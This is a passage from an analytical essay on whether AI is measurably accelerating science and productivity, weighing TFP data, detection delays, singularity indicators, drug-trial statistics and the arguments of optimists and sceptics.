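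TFP has risen less and may have stopped rising. Its growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, as updated in August 2026, shows TFP growing 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, but falling 0.4 percent after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. The adjustment is itself an estimate, so the fall does not show that technology went backwards. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure, a century of progress in a decade would require TFP growth of 12.5 to 15 percent a year.

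### The case for AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, is the most prominent economist to credit AI with raising US productivity. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He told Fortune (2026) that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The official figure, published later, was 2.2 percent. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

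The theory behind the harvest is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A company that adopts AI pays people to retrain staff and redesign procedures. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost but don't count the new skills and procedures as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the skills and procedures help produce goods, and measured productivity is too high because statisticians never recorded them as capital. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writes that with other technologies, productivity can be understated for well over a decade.

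The J-curve makes weak measured TFP growth compatible with large hidden gains from AI, so weak growth is only limited evidence against those gains. It is stronger evidence against the claim that firms are already harvesting them, because harvesting should make measured TFP growth speed up, and in 2025 it slowed.

Optimists have a better argument from the 1990s. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into high-growth and low-growth periods and estimates which one the economy is in. With data through 2025, the model estimates a 57 percent chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity and a 21 percent chance based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was well under way, the model showed a similar gap, with labour productivity again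 more encouraging than TFP. A real boom can therefore look ambiguous early on, though ambiguous data often aren't followed by one.

Brynjolfsson has also bet on the outcome with Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, a long-standing sceptic about new technology's effect on growth. The bet is registered on the website Long Bets (Marketplace, 2025). Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 to 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent for nearly seven years, so he needs only about 1 percent a year for the rest of the period. But he would win whatever caused the growth, and much of his lead dates from before most firms had tried generative AI.

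### The case for investment and the business cycle

Output per hour grew about 1 percentage point faster from 2023 to mid-2026 than from 2005 to 2022. Li attributes roughly 0.6 points of the difference to investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment, and only 0.2 to total factor productivity.

Some of the investment is in AI itself. Jason Furman estimates that data centres and related spending produced about 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. An economy can build data centres for years before they make anyone else more productive, so this growth reflects what companies expect from AI more than what it has done.

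Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the productivity gain to the labour market. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let the surplus shrink. Output has grown at about its old pace while growth in labour has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent. If Luck is right, the productivity gain will end once the surplus of workers is gone.

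Luck also finds that growth in capital has slowed. This is compatible with Li's finding because Li measures capital per hour worked, which can still rise if growth in hours slows much more than growth in capital.

Slow growth in hours is consistent with AI raising productivity, since firms that automate work may hire fewer people. Hours can also grow slowly without labour hoarding. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says the labour force is growing slowly. The Nightly notes that tighter immigration policy removes many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming, which raises average productivity even if no worker or firm becomes more productive.

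### Do the industries that use AI account for the gains?

If AI caused the acceleration, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Luck tested six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or which became more productive. His measure of hoarded labour did predict the cutbacks. However, the industry data end in 2024, so they don't cover the period when AI agents became good enough to do longer tasks.

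Using data through mid-2025, the Kansas City Fed economists Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller found that industries that had adopted more AI had faster productivity growth. But the information industry, for example, was already a leading contributor to overall productivity growth before the pandemic. AI adoption explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how much industries' contributions had changed since the 2010s. The gains were also uneven, and industries making up nearly two thirds of the economy together contributed nothing.

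Results for single sectors depend on the method. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, but Li finds that the sector's contribution to national growth has not increased. The difference could be because Li's figure accounts for the sector's size or because it covers only 2024 and 2025.

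Syverson's comparison across sectors shows a positive link between AI use and faster productivity growth, but the link is weak enough to be chance. Leaving out retail, where productivity sped up a lot with little AI use, more than doubles the size of the link, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. He remains undecided about AI's role, and thinks the timing counts against AI alone having started the acceleration, because it began when AI investment was still small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board are slightly more skeptical in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and think the pickup probably reflects earlier developments.

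The timing seems to me the hardest point for the AI explanation to get around.

AI may still have added to growth since 2025, when adoption and investment were much larger than before. The industry data are only beginning to cover that period.

### Other countries

AI tools are available across the rich world, so an acceleration confined to the United States would suggest a local cause. The latest British figures, in *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026), show that output per hour rose by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hours worked fell by 0.5 percent over the same year, so Britain too is producing more without more work.

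Measured British productivity growth since 2019 depends heavily on how hours are counted. Output per hour is 8.8 percent above its 2019 level by the new official method and 3.4 percent above it by the old one, which works out to growth of about 1.2 percent or 0.5 percent a year. Elsewhere there is little sign of a boom. In the third quarter of 2026, total output did not grow in Italy or Japan, and it shrank in France.

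Even a productivity boom that AI clearly caused would be indirect evidence about science. Productivity rises when an insurer uses a chatbot to handle claims faster, though no one has discovered anything, and it would not rise if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis.

| Indicator | Trend before 2023 | Latest value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity, computer chips | Fell 7% a year, 1971–2014 | One eighteenth of its 1971 level in 2014 | No reading for the AI period |
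| Research productivity, US economy | Fell 5% a year from the 1930s | Rough estimates from an 8% fall to a 17% rise since the 2010s | Decline may have slowed; too noisy to credit AI |
| Disruptiveness of papers | Fell 92–100%, 1945–2010, but disputed | Papers from 2010 | Cannot yet show an effect |
| New drugs approved by the FDA | Doubled from about 24 to 50 a year | 46 in 2025 | No rise |
| Drugs that pass all trial stages | 9.6%, then 7.9% | 7.9% for 2011–2020 | Early AI drugs promising, numbers tiny |
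| US output per hour | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 | 2.1% in the year to Q3 2026 | Faster; cause disputed |
| US TFP | 0.6% a year, 2007–2019 | 0.8% in 2025 | Slightly faster, but slowing |
| US TFP, adjusted for intensity of use | 0.5% a year, 2005–2022 | −0.4% in the year to Q2 2026 | No sustained rise |
| UK output per hour | Depends on how hours are counted | 2.5% in the year to Q3 2026 | Recent growth strong; too early to call a trend |

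## How soon an acceleration would show, and what would count as an early sign

Science could already be accelerating without any of these aggregates showing it. Discoveries take years to become products, companies take years more to reorganise around them, and growth varies so much from year to year that a real change can look like noise. How long an acceleration could go unnoticed depends mostly on its size. A modest one could take decades to show in national statistics, but a tenfold one would show almost as soon as it reached the economy.

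### From a discovery to a statistic

Drug development has one of the longest delays. Drugs usually take ten and a half years to go from first trial to approval, so a typical drug that the FDA approved in 2025 entered trials around 2015, years before ChatGPT. If AI doubled the supply of good drug candidates tomorrow, approvals would not fully reflect it until about 2037.

Other discoveries achieve little until people reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when computers had yet to raise measured productivity much. As Predictions Archive's *The Productivity Paradox* summarises his argument, electric motors existed in the 1880s, but factory productivity did not rise until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants.

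A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and let owners put machines wherever the work required. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, dates the start of that change to the 1900s and adds that builders also had to extend the power grid and firms had to retrain their workers. Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, compares the early stage with banks that use AI to check loan applications but leave the overall process unchanged. A laboratory that uses AI to write up the same experiments faster is at about the same stage.

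However, the analogy is a poor guide to dates. Daly counts nearly a century from the first work on electric power to the productivity gains, and dates the origins of AI to between the 1930s and 1950s. By that count, AI may be near the end of a similar delay, but counting from the release of ChatGPT puts it near the beginning.

The productivity J-curve of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adds a delay in measurement, because investment in learning to use AI goes unrecorded. This could hide a doubling of productivity growth for some years, but not a tenfold rise. Suppose true productivity grows by 2 percent a year while the statistics show 1 percent. Starting from zero, the unrecorded investment would have to reach about 5 percent of everything the economy produces after five years, which is plausible. If true growth were 12.5 percent, the rate that compressed progress requires, the investment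 would have to reach about 42 percent, which is implausible.

### How long noise can hide a change

Even after faster discovery raises productivity growth, economists still have to distinguish the rise from ordinary variation. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP series, for example, grew at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at a rate of 2.2 percent three quarters later.

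Averaging over more years reduces the noise. The standard error of the average, which measures its likely distance from the true trend, shrinks with the square root of the number of years. A rise in growth therefore stands out at two standard errors, a common test, after

$$\text{years} = \left(\frac{2 \times \text{standard deviation of yearly growth}}{\text{rise in average growth}}\right)^2$$

If growth averages 1 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a doubling to 2 percent takes nine years to stand out from normal variation. A rise to 3 percent takes a little over two years, so detecting it requires three annual figures. A tenfold rise shows in the first year.

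The actual figure for TFP is slightly worse. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports standard deviations of 1.7 points for American TFP growth and 1.5 points for growth in output per hour. The formula also understates the wait, because a real rise has only an even chance of passing the test after that many years. The last column of the table gives the wait for a four-in-five chance.

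| TFP growth rises from 1% to | Years, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 | Years, with the real 1.7 | Years for a four-in-five chance, with the real 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 225 | 289 | 583 |
| 2% | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| 3% | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows a boost about as large as seven saved hours a week could bring. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, that boost raises growth by 0.19 points at first, but the effect fades and will never show up in national statistics.

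These estimates are too low for small changes. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so each extra year adds less information than the formula assumes. With the persistence that Goto and colleagues estimate, a doubling takes about 18 years to detect, not 12. The old average is also uncertain. With only twelve years of data from before the change, a doubling takes more than three centuries to detect, though a rise to 3 percent still takes only about four years. A longer baseline helps, but the trend itself fell from about 2 percent in the 1960s to near zero by 1980.

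Productivity estimates are also revised after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of TFP growth in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent within nine months, and larger corrections can take much longer. In September 1996, official data showed that output per hour had grown by an average of 0.89 percent a year from 1989 to 1995, according to the FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026). That estimate had risen to 1.40 percent by 2000 and is now 1.51 percent.

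Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suspected that the official figures were too low. Daly recounts that Greenspan looked for evidence in individual industries, where trucking companies were using GPS to cut empty journeys and shops were using software to reduce inventory. He was right. Output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). By the formula, a rise of that size takes about three years to stand out, but only in the corrected data, which nobody had in 1996.

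Goto and colleagues find that early estimates of the trend in total factor productivity (TFP) show changes a few years late, sometimes show false ones around recessions, and settle after about five years. Twelve more years of data remove nearly two thirds of the uncertainty about a given year's trend, much more than revisions to that year's own figures do.

TFP growth averaged 1.3 percent from 2023 to 2025. With three years of data, two standard errors come to about 2 percentage points, so the trend could be anywhere from −0.7 to 3.3 percent. The trend might have doubled without anyone being able to tell, but it has not reached 12.5 percent. Flat aggregate data are therefore good evidence against a large acceleration that has already reached the economy, but almost none against a modest one or one that began recently in laboratories.

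### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year and looks for warning signs other than growth itself. In his model, the economy combines labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If one can easily replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the economy uses ever more information capital. Because the economy can produce more of this capital but not more labour, growth speeds up without limit. If capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years.

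An economy heading that way should show several changes in advance. Nordhaus checked for six of them in American data, in a study whose final version he published in 2021. Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab at Stanford now updates a related set of indicators every month. The table compares Nordhaus's 2017 results with the 1 July 2026 readings in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Warning sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
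|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
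| Productivity gains that the statistics miss | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus also extrapolated the two positive signs. Capital's share of income was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100, which is about the share at which growth passes 20 percent in his simulation. The 2021 version also put the singularity at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

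A straight-line extrapolation assumes that AI will not speed anything up, which is the point in dispute. The tests are also only loosely related to discovery. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Capital could therefore come to dominate the economy without scientists discovering anything faster, and science could accelerate without changing capital's share. Runaway growth also does not necessarily require an elasticity above 1. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data as it grows, the data make machines more productive, and output can explode without that condition.

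Stanford's researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate how far each of twelve indicators would normally stray from its 2010 level. They call a reading mild evidence if it is higher than at least 80 percent of the simulations, and strong evidence if higher than at least 95 percent. In July they rated two indicators strong, four mild and six neutral. Chance would put two or three of the twelve above the 80 percent line, so six is more than expected, but several indicators overlap. Both strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets, continue trends that predate generative AI. Because the comparison is with 2010, a steady rise since then counts as evidence even if it never sped up. The indicators closest to this question, growth in output, output per hour and TFP, were all neutral.

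Real interest rates were one of the four mild signs in July, though an undated version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rates them neutral. Interest rates could rise before growth does, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Investment can also rise early. The five largest American technology firms spent \$380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the expected rise in investment through 2027 fits a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. But heavy government borrowing also raises interest rates, and both signs reflect what investors expect, which may not happen.

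### Signs in the order they would appear

More direct signs have to come from research itself. The table lists eight candidates, roughly from earliest to latest. The thresholds are rough proposals, and some follow from the calculations below.

| Sign | Threshold | Present reading | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials on a fixed task | At least 1.5x from each of three successive AI generations, on laboratory tasks too | 1.8x between two models, on one computing task | A task that suits AI or resembles its training data |
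| Time from idea to tested result | Median halves, and results replicate as often as before | No regular measure across science | Easier questions, fewer checks |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses | Shrinks while laboratories run more tests | Larger than three years earlier for 41% of scientists surveyed | Discarding old ideas, larger budgets |
| Solved share of problem lists in experimental fields | Three times the usual number in a year, and again with later models | Best comparison is mathematics: 17 of 68 Erdős problems in under three months | Easy problems, changes to the list |
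| Cost per experiment | Cost per confirmed result halves in five years | No broad measure; about \$2,500 of human work per 1% gain in one AI contest | Cheaper supplies, smaller experiments |
| Trial starts | Up by half, with at least 40% of AI-discovered drugs passing phase II over 70 trials | 4 of 10 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase II by the 2024 count | More funding, weaker candidates |
| Drug approvals | Above 64 in one year, or above 60 on average over two | 46 in 2025 | Looser rules, minor variations on old drugs |
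| TFP | Averages at least 3% for three years, excluding a rebound from recession | 0.8% in 2025 | Recovery, mismeasured inputs, revisions |

Trials on a fixed task can give the earliest sign because researchers can repeat them soon after each new model appears, but they are the furthest from a finished discovery. If each of three generations of models brought the 1.8x gain from METR's pilot, people would do the task 5.8 times as fast. But if AI helped with only 38 percent of a project's hours, the whole project would go about 1.5 times as fast. The trials therefore need to include whole projects before researchers can infer much about a field from them.

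The next two signs, the backlog of untested ideas and the share of tests that succeed, depend on each other. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas a year and has twenty waiting, so a new idea waits two years. AI then helps its scientists come up with fifteen ideas a year instead of ten. After four years, forty ideas are waiting and a new one waits four years, though the laboratory still tests ten a year. A growing backlog is therefore a sign of a bottleneck, unless AI can pick out the best ideas to test first. In that case the wait matters less, and more of the tests should succeed.

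Lists of unsolved problems would show an acceleration much sooner than TFP. Suppose scientists usually solve two of the 100 problems on a field's list each year. At that rate they would have less than a 2 percent chance of solving six or more in one year, so a tripling could show within a year. A doubling would take about two years to stand out, compared with twelve for TFP. Capability indices are also a sensitive measure for AI research, and METR used them to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration after only about a year. A biology list might contain proteins of unknown function, with independent laboratories confirming each answer. Whoever compiles the list would have to fix it in advance, as Bloom did for mathematics.

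METR has tried to measure how much work progress takes in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, and that each 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 such gains in a row, or some 5,600 hours of work. METR calls the estimate very uncertain. Contributors told METR that most of the time went into ideas that failed, so a laboratory measuring its cost per confirmed result should also include spending on failures. METR also let six AI models work on the contest, each with up to \$10,000 for computing and running costs, but they have so far contributed little.

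Trial starts could rise a decade before approvals, but companies can also start more trials by testing worse drugs. If the number of starts doubled and the success rate halved, patients would get no more new drugs than before. The phase II success rate is a useful check because results usually arrive about six years after a drug enters trials, more than four years before approval. If AI-discovered drugs really pass phase II 40 percent of the time instead of 29 percent, it would take about 70 completed trials to distinguish the difference from chance.

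Drug approvals would show an acceleration late, but the yearly count is not very noisy. It has averaged about 50 since 2018, with a standard deviation of roughly seven, so a lasting rise to 60 would stand out within two years. Approvals had already doubled before generative AI, so attributing even a clear rise to AI would require evidence that AI helped find the drugs. Total factor productivity would also show an acceleration late, and it is noisy.

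### What would count against an acceleration

If discovery is accelerating but products are slow to arrive, the early signs should strengthen first. If those signs stalled, that would be the most useful evidence against an acceleration, and it could come long before TFP data could settle the question.

In trials on a fixed task, the gains might shrink with each generation of AI, say from 1.8x to 1.3x to 1.1x. On problem lists, AI might solve a large first batch and then very few, which would point to a level gain. The time from idea to tested result might stay the same through several generations of much better models, which would mean that faster tasks were not producing faster projects. If AI-discovered drugs still passed phase II only 29 percent of the time after 70 trials, AI would probably be supplying candidates faster without choosing better ones.

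AI could also do a growing share of research while the number of confirmed results stayed flat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of this in AI research, where more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The most informative data on this are private, and the paper suggests that AI companies share them with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

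If the early signs did not change, that would be evidence against an acceleration from current AI, but not necessarily against Amodei's forecast, whose timeline begins only when AI can do a researcher's whole job. To make the forecast testable, its supporters would have to agree in advance which systems qualify and by what date the early signs should have changed.

TFP growth could eventually show whether a large acceleration has occurred. If one began in 2028, the resulting products might take about a decade to arrive, and a rise in TFP growth to 3 percent would take another three to six years to detect. TFP growth still near 1 percent in the mid-2040s would be strong evidence that no such acceleration had happened.

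## How optimists and sceptics read the same evidence

National statistics may not settle the question before the 2040s, so for now people argue from less direct evidence. They disagree about what this evidence implies, but hardly anyone disputes the main facts: scientists report saving hours, AI has proved famous theorems, AI research seems to have sped up, and the aggregate indicators have barely changed.

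Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expect AI to transform science within about a decade, and Cotra expects AI research itself to keep accelerating. The doubters include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist at New York University. All four think AI has some use. Requarth credits it with advances in protein biology and nuclear fusion, and according to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu complains that the public debate cannot acknowledge both AI's real capabilities and its possible harms.

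### Two readings of four facts

Requarth (2026) argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that AI mostly helps scientists compete in a system that rewards the wrong things. American scientists spend roughly 45 percent of their time on administration, and grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to over 100. AI could write much of this paperwork, but applicants would still compete for the same money. Britain's national research funder approves about 19 percent of applications. If everyone used AI to apply twice as often, the approval rate would fall below 10 percent and the funder would pay for no more research than before.

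Amodei's theory of discovery gives another reason to doubt that saved hours can predict future progress. He thinks a few very talented people make most of the advances that matter. If he is right, the time ordinary scientists save with today's tools is a poor guide to what happens once AI can do the work of those few.

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that asking people how long their current work would take without AI overstates the benefit, because people drift towards tasks that AI is good at, including low-value ones. The OpenAI survey that produced the 1.9-fold estimate asked scientists almost exactly that question.

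The proofs look most impressive to anyone who shares Hassabis's view that AI should first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he repeated this view in October 2026 and said he hopes to work on fundamental physics with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. On that view, the autumn's proofs matter less for mathematics than as a sign of what similar systems will do in other fields.

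Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When leading AI agents were given open-ended AI research to do, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers they wrote. A proof in Lean is about as easy to check as research gets, so the autumn's results do not show that the gap is closing. But in a September 2026 note, Narayanan does not rest his case on the agents' weaknesses, because AI could overcome them in the near future.

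People disagree most sharply about the speedup in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. After METR's assessment, Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. It had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

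Narayanan had already warned against this kind of inference. He argued that delegating a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks does not automate a whole research process or guarantee faster progress. He cited software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. METR's later estimate is evidence that automation has already sped up progress, at least in AI research, but it does not show that the speedup will feed on itself or spread to other fields.

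Tadepalli (2026) makes the second point in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, after largely endorsing METR's findings. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments contributed, and METR's figures on training compute would not rule that out. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one, while Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold the evidence.

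Optimists and sceptics disagree least about the weak aggregate data, because both expected it. In the optimistic essay *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) concedes that it is far too early to judge AI's effect on TFP. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over the next decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His original calculation left out any change in how science is done, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. The forecast therefore assumes that science does not accelerate, so it is not evidence that science won't.

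### Whether producing more can slow progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond doubting the gains and suggest that AI could hinder progress. The number of papers has grown exponentially while progress, by most measures, has slowed, which they call the production-progress paradox. AI could widen the gap because universities reward quantity and AI makes it easier to produce more papers. Narayanan adds that scientists who all use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. Requarth borrows the essay's comparison of increasing output to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

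A bottleneck can waste extra papers, but those papers slow progress only if they keep scientists from finding good ones. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 matter, and its members have time to read 500 carefully. If they can't tell in advance which ones matter, they find about 50. AI then raises the total to 1,200 papers, of which 110 matter. Readers now find only about 46, even though scientists have produced more important work.

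This result holds only if the extra papers are worse than average and readers get no better at choosing. If 120 of the 1,200 papers mattered, readers would find 50 again, so progress would continue at the same rate despite the extra papers. If AI helped readers pick out good papers, progress could speed up.

The second condition has some support, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished prose no longer signals careful work, which makes choosing harder. The first has less, because nobody has measured how many of the extra papers matter. The extra volume is also smaller than Requarth assumes. He cites the threefold difference in output and the rise of up to 60 percent, but closer comparisons reduce these to about 10 percent and 7 to 25 percent, respectively. This weakens both the optimists' evidence and the sceptics' warning. Bekkerman and colleagues also did not find that topics narrowed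 faster in most fields after 2022.

The history behind the paradox has other explanations. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, writes that the White House science office seems to blame universities and funding agencies, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. If the economists are right, scientists produce more papers because progress is difficult, and making them produce fewer would not help.

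Smith cites a third explanation for the fall in research productivity, from Ekerdt and Wu, who estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average researcher's ability by 37 to 53 percent. That would at most roughly halve productivity, a small part of the 41-fold fall since the 1930s. The less able researchers would also still add to total output, even as they lowered the average.

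Mathematics counts against the strong version of the argument. Computers check the proofs, so bad ones take up little attention. The 17 solutions to a fixed list of Erdős problems also measure progress rather than paper production. Narayanan argues that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He has a point, but a sceptic could use it to dismiss almost any early sign of acceleration. The paradox is a good reason to expect science to lose part of the gain from AI, but the evidence that AI has made science slower is weak.

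### What the two sides disagree about

Clinical trials show most clearly how much depends on replacing slow steps. In an interview that Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, criticises, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. There is a sound argument behind this. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect:

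$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $\delta$ is the size of the effect relative to the variation between patients. A trial that needs 400 patients, recruits 20 a month, and follows each for a year takes 32 months. If the drug had twice the effect, the trial would need 100 patients and take 17 months.

However, a better drug does not shorten the year of follow-up, and a small trial reveals less about safety. If 50 of the 100 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 6 percent. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, which could shift unresolved risk onto patients. Teslo objects more broadly that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

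The two sides partly agree about institutions. Amodei wants the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so he too expects institutions to be a constraint. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make drug testing faster, and criticise people who only point out that it is a bottleneck. The two sides still disagree about whether institutions will change quickly enough.

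In September, Amodei repeated that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or by 2036 at the latest. A typical drug entering trials today would reach patients in 2037. Unless trials get shorter, the cures would have to come mostly from drugs already in trials.

Laboratory automation matters for the same reason. Where physical work takes 40 percent of a project's hours, robots that took on half of that work would raise the limit on the project's speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that AI has to fail in the real world to learn from it, which takes time and willing test subjects. A robot that ruins a tray of cells does less harm than a self-driving car that hits someone, so automation may come to laboratories sooner than to roads, though it would not make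 the cells grow faster.

Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, shows how long the physical steps can take even with excellent software. DeepMind spun it off in 2021, and Isomorphic says its latest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. As of October 2026, the company still planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year.

Better AI could change all this if it arrives soon. During 2026, Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years away to 2–3. In June he said AI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's abilities kept rising with computing power as they had before for another year or two. By September he wanted companies to slow down for safety, which may also delay the cures he predicts. Narayanan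 expects no sudden change even if AI can do every task that people can specify, because people will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks.

The sides also start from different histories. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but depended on people and organisations to adapt. Amodei starts from more than a decade in which AI has improved predictably with computing power. Both patterns could continue, because the first concerns how society adopts a technology and the second how quickly the technology improves. For example, models could improve every few months while hospitals took ten years to change.

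People who agree on the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they start from different beliefs. Suppose METR's result is three times as likely if compressed progress is coming as if it isn't. Someone who put the chance of compressed progress at 50 percent should raise it to 75 percent, but someone who started at 5 percent should raise it only to about 14 percent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

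### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasters who believe in rapid progress have recently underestimated AI too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimates imply a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. The lower estimate, which includes other developers, would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range.

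Greenblatt's forecast followed sensibly from what he believed about individual researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a private estimate from him that AI made AI researchers' labour 1.7 times as productive. By Cotra's method, that would speed up algorithmic progress by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3 times, and overall progress by 1.15 to 1.2 times. If METR is right, he probably underestimated how much AI helped researchers. In April, Anthropic's staff had put their own speedup at about fourfold. Discounting that figure was reasonable, because developers in METR's first trial had misjudged AI's effect, but it may have been a mistake.

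On 14 January, Cotra made forecasts for 2026. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

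The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts furthest. In August its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that by 2029 AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A single, heavily redacted METR report prompted this large change, so the forecasts could easily move back.

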